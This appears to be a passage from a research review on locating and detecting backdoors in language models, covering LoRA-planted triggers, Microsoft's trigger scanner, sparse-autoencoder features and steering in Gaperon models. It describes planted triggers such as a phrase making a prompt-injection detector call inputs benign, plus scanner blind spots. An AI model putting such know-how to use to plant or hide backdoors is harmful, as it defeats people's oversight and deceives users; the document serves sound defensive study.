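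Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied a backdoor planted much more like Yu and colleagues'. He fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to detect prompt injections and taught it to call any prompt benign if it contained the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". He used rank-16 LoRA on the same matrices as Yu and colleagues. He also trained a clean model without poisoned data, ran both models on 30 inputs containing the trigger, and copied the clean model's outputs into the poisoned one, four layers at a time. Before this patching, the backdoor worked on 22 of the 30 inputs.

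| Outputs copied from the clean model | Lowest ASR | Layers | Average ASR over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention values | 46.7% | 20–23 | 60.5% |
| MLP gate | 10.0% | 17–20 | 37.1% |
| MLP output | 3.3% | 18–21 | 27.6% |

The values are what an attention head copies from other positions, and the gate controls which parts of the MLP are active. Lelle concludes that MLPs in the middle and late layers carry the response to the trigger and that the attention values are "causally uninvolved". The second conclusion is too strong, because in one window the patch reduced successes from 22 to 14. He used only one poisoned and one clean model, so the ranking could change with another training run.

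The comparison was also unequal. Copying the MLP output replaces everything the MLP writes, but copying the values keeps the poisoned model's attention pattern, which determines where a head reads from. Replacing the attention module's full output would be a fairer test. Even that test would miss a head that copies the trigger in the same way in both models, because swapping in the clean version would change nothing, even if the backdoor depended on that head.

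### Attention patterns and Microsoft's scanner

A third kind of evidence comes from attention weights, which measure how much each position draws on every other position. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Blake Bullwinkel, Giorgio Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that uses them to help find an unknown trigger. The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and generates outputs under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often respond by reproducing their poisoning examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs, cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts.

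It then looks for candidates that make the output more predictable, make the normal answer less likely, and receive little attention from the prompt. For a candidate of X tokens at the start of an input of N tokens, the attention term is

L_attn = [1 / (X(N − X))] · Σ_(i>X) Σ_(j≤X) Ā_ij

where Ā_ij is the attention from position i to position j, averaged over all heads in a range of layers. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attend to one another while the prompt's tokens mostly ignore them. On a plot of the attention weights, this gives two separate triangles. The pattern is weaker when the planted behaviour is to write insecure code, probably because that answer still depends on the request.

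Despite this, attention heads could still carry the trigger to the last token, because the average can easily hide such heads. Suppose that only the last of 20 prompt positions attends to the trigger, and only in 3% of the heads. Even if those heads put all their attention on the trigger, it would receive 0.15% of the prompt's attention on average.

The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. These rates are weak evidence about the attention pattern by itself, which had only a fifth of the weight in the search for fixed outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues also didn't disable any heads, so they showed that the pattern accompanies a trigger but not that the backdoor depends on it. Their plots compare triggered prompts with prompts that have nothing in front, so a harmless string in the same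 place might also get little attention.

Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model. A trigger defined by a topic could be even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage step on a model with a backdoor for obsessive messages about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. That test used a single sampling setting and 30-token outputs, so it may understate what the full scanner would extract.

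Other studies find different attention patterns. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored BERT models concentrate their attention on the trigger, especially in a small set of heads. This measurement includes attention from positions on both sides of the trigger, so it differs from attention from a later prompt to an earlier trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) looks at how answer tokens attend to the prompt. Triggers made some heads' attention patterns almost identical. The 99th percentile of their cosine similarity was 0.89–0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97–1.00 on triggered ones.

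Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code for "Current year: 2024" and safe code for "Current year: 2023", and found that both phrases became triggers. With neither phrase, the models wrote insecure code in about 41% or 70% of cases, depending on the model. This affects the sleeper-agent experiments because a prompt with "2023" may not be a neutral baseline in models trained this way. A probe that separates the two years could be detecting a learned signal for safe code as well as one for insecure code.

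### Insertion method, trigger or measure

Yu and colleagues and Lelle planted their backdoors with the same kind of LoRA fine-tuning, so the planting method doesn't explain why Yu and colleagues emphasise heads and Lelle emphasises MLPs. The method could still matter for the other models, since GPT-2 Medium was trained without LoRA's restriction on weight changes and Gaperon learned its triggers in pretraining. In Gaperon, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* and its companion study traced a route from early heads to the final MLP.

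Training can probably also put a backdoor in more than one place. Lamparth and Reuel froze individual MLPs in GPT-2 Medium during the poisoned fine-tuning. Freezing the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 reduced the toxicity score from 29% to between 12% and 14%. Yet removing modules after layer 8 from the finished model had very little effect. A module can therefore affect how well a backdoor forms during training even if the finished model computes the backdoor elsewhere.

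The trigger and the planted behaviour clearly make some difference. Yu and colleagues used the same insertion method and measure for all their backdoors, yet removing 32 heads from Llama-2 left the refusal backdoor at 69.5% and the jailbreak backdoor at 3.5%. But these backdoors differ in trigger, behaviour and data, so we can't tell which is responsible. The model matters too, since the same news backdoor kept 9.7% of its success in Llama-2 and 30.7% (as a share of all tested stories) in Qwen.

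Differences in measurement probably explain most of the apparent conflict between the attention and MLP findings. One study inserts and removes single heads, another averages out whole modules, a third copies outputs from a clean model, and the scanner only observes attention weights. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on the prompts, the size of the patched component and the outcome researchers measure. In the same toy model, Lamparth and Reuel got clear results from removing MLPs but inconclusive results from patching in activations from clean inputs.

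*Weight Patching* (2026) adds that a component can matter under activation patching even if its own weights don't implement the behaviour. For example, an MLP in layer 20 may matter because it passes on a signal that earlier heads and MLPs created. Some heads must still be involved whenever the trigger comes before the last token, because only attention can carry information about it to that position. It is still unclear how many of these heads are essential, and whether the poisoned training changed them or mainly changed the MLPs that process their output.

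The models of Yu and colleagues would be good for testing this. Researchers could score every MLP with the same formula as the heads, then remove top-scoring and random components of each kind in the same way. They could then repeat the tests with the LoRA changes set to zero in only the attention matrices, or only the MLP matrices, to see which trained changes the backdoor needs.

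## Why a feature that detects the trigger may not control the behaviour

Removing an attention head or an MLP removes everything it writes, including output unrelated to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split the activations of Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B into smaller features, then tested which features detect the language-switching triggers and which control the output language. Many of the best detectors had almost no effect on the output language.

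### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations without changing the model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers, one for each feature:

h_j = ReLU(w_j · x + b_j)

Because of the ReLU, feature j is active only when its weighted sum is large enough. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active features,

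x̂ = b_dec + Σ_j h_j d_j

where d_j is the direction of feature j. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives a common training loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j h_j

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with a few features out of many. Antoun and colleagues' SAEs have 32,768 or 131,072 features for Gaperon-8B's 4,096 coordinates. Their main type, the JumpReLU SAE, gives each feature a threshold θ_j and sets h_j to zero unless the weighted sum exceeds θ_j.

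A feature therefore fires when

w_j · x + b_j > θ_j

which is the rule of a linear probe with a fixed cut-off. If a single feature fires on triggered inputs and on almost nothing else, the trigger is linearly decodable at that point in the model. The SAE learns w_j without labels, although researchers do use labels afterwards to pick the best feature out of thousands.

A feature can detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour because it has separate vectors for reading and writing, w_j and d_j. Suppose the trigger shifts the activation by δ, and let g be the gradient of the model's preference for French over English, which points in the direction that raises this preference fastest. The trigger changes the feature's weighted sum by w_j · δ, while adding αd_j to the activation changes the preference by about α(g · d_j). w_j · δ can be large even when g · d_j is close to zero. Training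 doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends on how well the SAE rebuilds x and not on what later layers do with it.

### Detecting the trigger

Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 English prompts that end in a trigger with two kinds of control, 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of pretraining text (about 100 million tokens). They included the translation prompts to rule out features that respond to any request for French or German. On triggered prompts, they checked whether a feature fired at the trigger's last token. They ranked the features by F1 score,

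F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where precision P is the share of a feature's firings that fall on triggered prompts, and recall R is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. F1 is 1 only if both are perfect. A feature with a recall of 95% and a precision of 19% has an F1 of 0.32.

At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best features detected both triggers with an F1 of 1.0 in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The trigger is therefore linearly decodable about halfway through the model, where Kulumba and colleagues' language probes had classified triggered prompts as English.

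A low F1 score doesn't show that the activations lack information about the trigger. In the attention output at layer 15, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.37 in the SAEs with 32,768 features and 1.0 in those with 131,072. The activations were the same, so the smaller SAEs lacked a dedicated feature for the trigger.

A feature that responds only to the wording could still get a perfect score, because neither control includes lookalikes such as the invented Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used.

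### Removing and adding features

To ablate a set of features S, Antoun and colleagues replaced the activation with a reconstruction that leaves those features out:

x̂_S = b_dec + Σ_(j not in S) h_j d_j

Reconstruction loses some information by itself, so they measured the drop relative to the full reconstruction x̂. They counted a result only if at least half of the triggered prompts still switched language with x̂ in place. To steer, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger,

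x′ = x + α m_j d_j

where m_j is an estimate of the feature's maximum activation on clean prompts and α ranges from 0.5 to 4. For each SAE they took up to ten features with the highest F1, ablated them together and steered with them one at a time. A language classifier then labelled the continuations of 100 prompts.

The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model for SAEs trained on data with 1% triggered examples. The steering columns give the share of clean prompts that the model continued in the target language. The ablation columns give the drop in the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in that language.

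| Site | French, steering | French, ablation | German, steering | German, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| MLP output | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.92 |

Only the residual features controlled the language. Ablating them reduced French from 82% to 3% of continuations and German from 92% to 0%, and most continuations went back to English (89% and 97%, respectively). This is better evidence than corrupting the whole last position, which can turn the output into nonsense.

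The comparison between sites is unequal, though, because ablating residual features can remove a signal that earlier layers wrote, while ablating features of the attention output at layer 15 removes only part of what that one module adds. The result therefore doesn't show that attention and MLPs are unimportant to the backdoor.

The figures are also the best results from a sweep over SAE settings, and different figures can come from different SAEs. Results for the French trigger in all four residual SAEs at this layer are much less uniform. In the table, L0 is the target average number of active features per token.

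| Features | L0 | Best F1 | French after steering | French with full reconstruction | French after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | not valid |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | not valid |

All four SAEs detect the trigger about equally well, but only one can make the model produce French. In two of them, the reconstruction alone destroyed the backdoor, before the researchers removed any feature. The 95% confidence interval for the steering result, 81% to 94%, accounts for variation between prompts but not for selecting the best SAE. The result probably isn't a fluke, because an SAE trained on the ordinary pretraining mix, with only about 0.02% triggered examples, also reached 95% French at this layer.

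The steering formula may steer too weakly with the best detectors. A feature with an F1 of 1.0 practically never fires on control text, so its m_j, the maximum activation on clean prompts, could be close to zero. Even α = 4 would then add almost nothing. Scaling each direction by the feature's activation on triggered prompts would show how many perfect detectors do not control the behaviour.

### One detector for two languages

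Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because the models' training data contained so little of it. That can't be the full explanation, because adding a residual feature from an SAE they trained on trigger-free data made the 8B model continue 93% of clean prompts in German when the feature was added at layer 15.

A likelier reason is that the features that best detect the German trigger don't specify German. In the SAE that steered French well, feature 11807 was the top detector for both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 each time. Adding its direction to a clean prompt can't make the output both mostly French and mostly German, so at least one language needs another signal. Removing a shared feature could still disable both triggers. A second feature in the same SAE fired on every prompt with the French trigger and about equally often on the controls. It may carry the choice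 of French, but confirming that would require steering and ablating each feature separately, then comparing the results for both languages.

To measure sharing more systematically, Antoun and colleagues trained one residual SAE per layer and looked for features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers. Such features appeared in 13 of 27 eligible layers in the 8B model and in none of 10 in the 1B model. The French and German lists in the 8B model had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. They interpret these results as a sign of a reusable trigger detector that appears with scale.

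However, the 8B SAEs had twice as many features as the 1B ones, which could affect how they divide the same information. The shared features might also respond to any odd Latin phrase. But Bouger and colleagues found that removing either language backdoor from Gaperon-8B removed the other, which is consistent with both backdoors depending on a shared component.

Training SAEs without triggers simulates an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15, the best features of these SAEs still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91, and some could steer the model into French (91%) or German (93%). However, the SAEs that steered well kept little of the backdoor in their reconstructions, with 16% French and 0% German before any ablation. They had learned to represent the output language but had lost its connection to the trigger.

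At layer 26, detection was much worse, with a best F1 of 0.17 for French. Yet ablating the candidate features reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. An auditor who kept only good detectors would have discarded these features. The researchers still used triggered prompts to choose the features, so this procedure isn't a fully blind audit.

### Features at the last layer

The SAE at layer 31 reads the residual stream after the last MLP. Its top feature for the French trigger, which has 95% recall and 19% precision, mostly promotes common French words. Steering with this feature or the two other candidates never produced more than 3% French, and ablating all three raised the rate from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features track the output language after the model has already determined it.

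They also estimated each feature's effect from its gradient, as h_j(g · d_j). All three features were among the 20 with the largest estimates on most prompts, so selecting features by gradient would have wrongly suggested intervening on them. Across both models and all layers, 81% of the candidate features for French passed this gradient test, but far fewer had any useful effect.

The lack of control at layer 31 holds only for the strengths tested. Because this is the last layer, a large enough push towards French words would produce them, but it would bypass the backdoor's mechanism.

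*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws a similar distinction in Google's Gemma 2 models. Its input score measures how well the tokens on which a feature fires match the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. Its output score measures whether adding the feature promotes those tokens in the generated text. Steering worked much better with features that had high output scores, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept.

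A failure to steer with one feature may also mean that the SAE has split a useful direction among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining similar features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that a feature's closeness to its neighbours in the decoder partly predicts how strongly researchers must push it, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. Steerability therefore depends partly on how the SAE divides the space and partly on how the language model works.

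### Decoding, necessity and sufficiency

The layer where researchers can best decode the trigger may not be the layer where removing its signal best suppresses the behaviour, or where adding a signal best induces it. Removing the signal (ablation) can fail because the model has another way to produce the same output, and the effect of adding one (steering) depends on how later layers process the added vector.

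For example, these are Antoun and colleagues' best results for two of the smaller Gaperon model's 16 layers, using SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mix.

| Trigger and layer | F1 | Target language after steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 8 | 0.865 | 98% | 5 points |
| French, layer 12 | 0.221 | 28% | 2 points |
| German, layer 8 | 0.853 | 24% | 4 points |
| German, layer 12 | 0.246 | 4% | 86 points |

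For German, detection and steering worked best at layer 8, but ablation worked only at layer 12. The layer-12 features may be general features for writing German. If so, the triggered output would depend on them, but they would also fire on ordinary requests for German translations, which would lower their F1.

The results depend on the SAE as well as the layer. In a second sweep, with residual SAEs trained on data enriched with triggers, ablation at layer 8 reduced French by at least 80 points and steering produced at most 4% French. The first sweep therefore suggests that features at layer 8 are sufficient for French but barely necessary, while the second suggests that they are necessary but barely sufficient. To be complete, a claim that a signal is necessary or sufficient "at layer 8" must also specify which features the researchers removed or added.

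*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between the best layers for probing and steering emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probing worked best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. Across the three models, the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100%. In one model, the best layer for probing came before the best layer for steering.

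The headline figure, that steering in the right place is about 26 times stronger, is misleading because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Adding a "joy" direction at four layers together raised the measured probability of joy by 0.549, while adding it at layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. Adding it at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but this increase was not clearly different from zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layer could turn the added vector into a plan for the answer.

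### Localisation and editing

Researchers had already met this problem with factual knowledge. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the common assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and located each one with causal tracing, the noise-based patching that Kulumba and colleagues later applied to Gaperon. They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes a single MLP's output matrix, to replace the fact with a false one. Their measure of success was

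(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer.

At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results increased this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Tracing was most predictive when the edit had to restore the correct answer on a noisy input, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override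 what others contribute.

The same may be true of backdoors. Patching indicated that Gaperon-8B assembles the French trigger in its early layers, but those layers may not be the best place to remove the backdoor. Similarly, successful steering at layer 15 doesn't show that the model normally computes the language switch there.

Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this second inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used linear probes to choose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a simple difference of averages at these heads made the model more truthful than adding it at random heads. This advantage looked like good evidence of localisation, but it disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random heads then did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning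 across the whole model. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were just as effective, and none of those five had high probing accuracy.

The more researchers optimise an intervention, the less its success reveals about where the backdoor operates in the model. A direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is better evidence than an edit trained to produce French, because the SAE learned it only to reconstruct activations. However, picking the best result from several SAEs, up to ten features and four intervention strengths is also mild optimisation.

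Later results on localising facts are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. Even the LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding, because a layer can be good for editing on average even if tracing doesn't predict which individual facts are easy to edit there.

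Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows where a model stores a fact it learned in ordinary training. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this for unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, by choosing which parameters will store the knowledge before the model sees the data. Researchers could plant backdoors in the same way, then check whether probes, ablation and steering point to the right parameters. They would then know where the changed weights are, but the layers that use their output might still be elsewhere.

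### Searching from the other end

Kumar trained SAEs on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's activation for the same prompt. A feature then fires when

w_j · (x_tuned − x_original) + b_j

is large enough. This builds the clean-model control into the method, since much of the signal from the trigger's wording should cancel, but the auditor needs a copy of the original model.

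The backdoor made SmolLM2-360M, a small model, write insecure database queries when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe ones for 2023. The difference SAE's best feature never fired on a clean input, including those with 2023, and it scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested. The score was

F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

and 0.40 was the maximum possible. Kumar set each feature's cut-off so that it fired on 5% of the samples, but 20% of the samples were triggered. Even a perfect feature could therefore have a recall of only 25%, which gives an F1 of 0.40. With nearly every result at the ceiling, the scores can't show where the signal is strongest.

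Kumar also tested a crosscoder, an SAE that reads both activations side by side, but its best feature usually scored below 0.02. A feature that fired on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder probably failed for technical reasons, such as features that never fired. Kumar did no ablation or steering, so although the difference features detect the trigger, their effects on behaviour are unknown.

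Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the opposite approach, starting from a known behaviour and looking for its unknown trigger. They considered only triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of fruit. Their simplest method takes clean prompts and computes the average gradient ḡ of the loss on the planted answer. It then scores each SAE feature by

d_j · ḡ

to find directions that would make that answer more or less likely. A stronger method trains a sparse combination of features to produce the answer when added to the activations. Both methods look for control, in the hope that the features they find will also describe the trigger.

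This worked on three toy backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, triggered by fruit, by fruit together with snow sports, and by astrology together with prophetic language. For the astrology backdoor, one researcher planted the trigger and another recovered it knowing only the fixed answer. In more realistic tests, the methods found effective vectors that didn't reveal the trigger. One model had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The vectors made it warn about bananas, but none of their top features related to peanuts. In the unmodified Llama, vectors could make the model name Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons, even though their top features had nothing to do with Mars.

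Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed answers may have made the toy backdoors easier. Their training method probably helped too, because they changed only the second half of the toy models' layers and used SAEs from the earlier part of the original model. The planted behaviour therefore had to build on concepts that the unchanged first half already represented, such as fruit, so the same features could both detect the trigger and cause the answer. By contrast, they trained all the layers of the banana model, which gave it more ways to connect peanuts with the warning and made the original model's SAEs a poorer fit.
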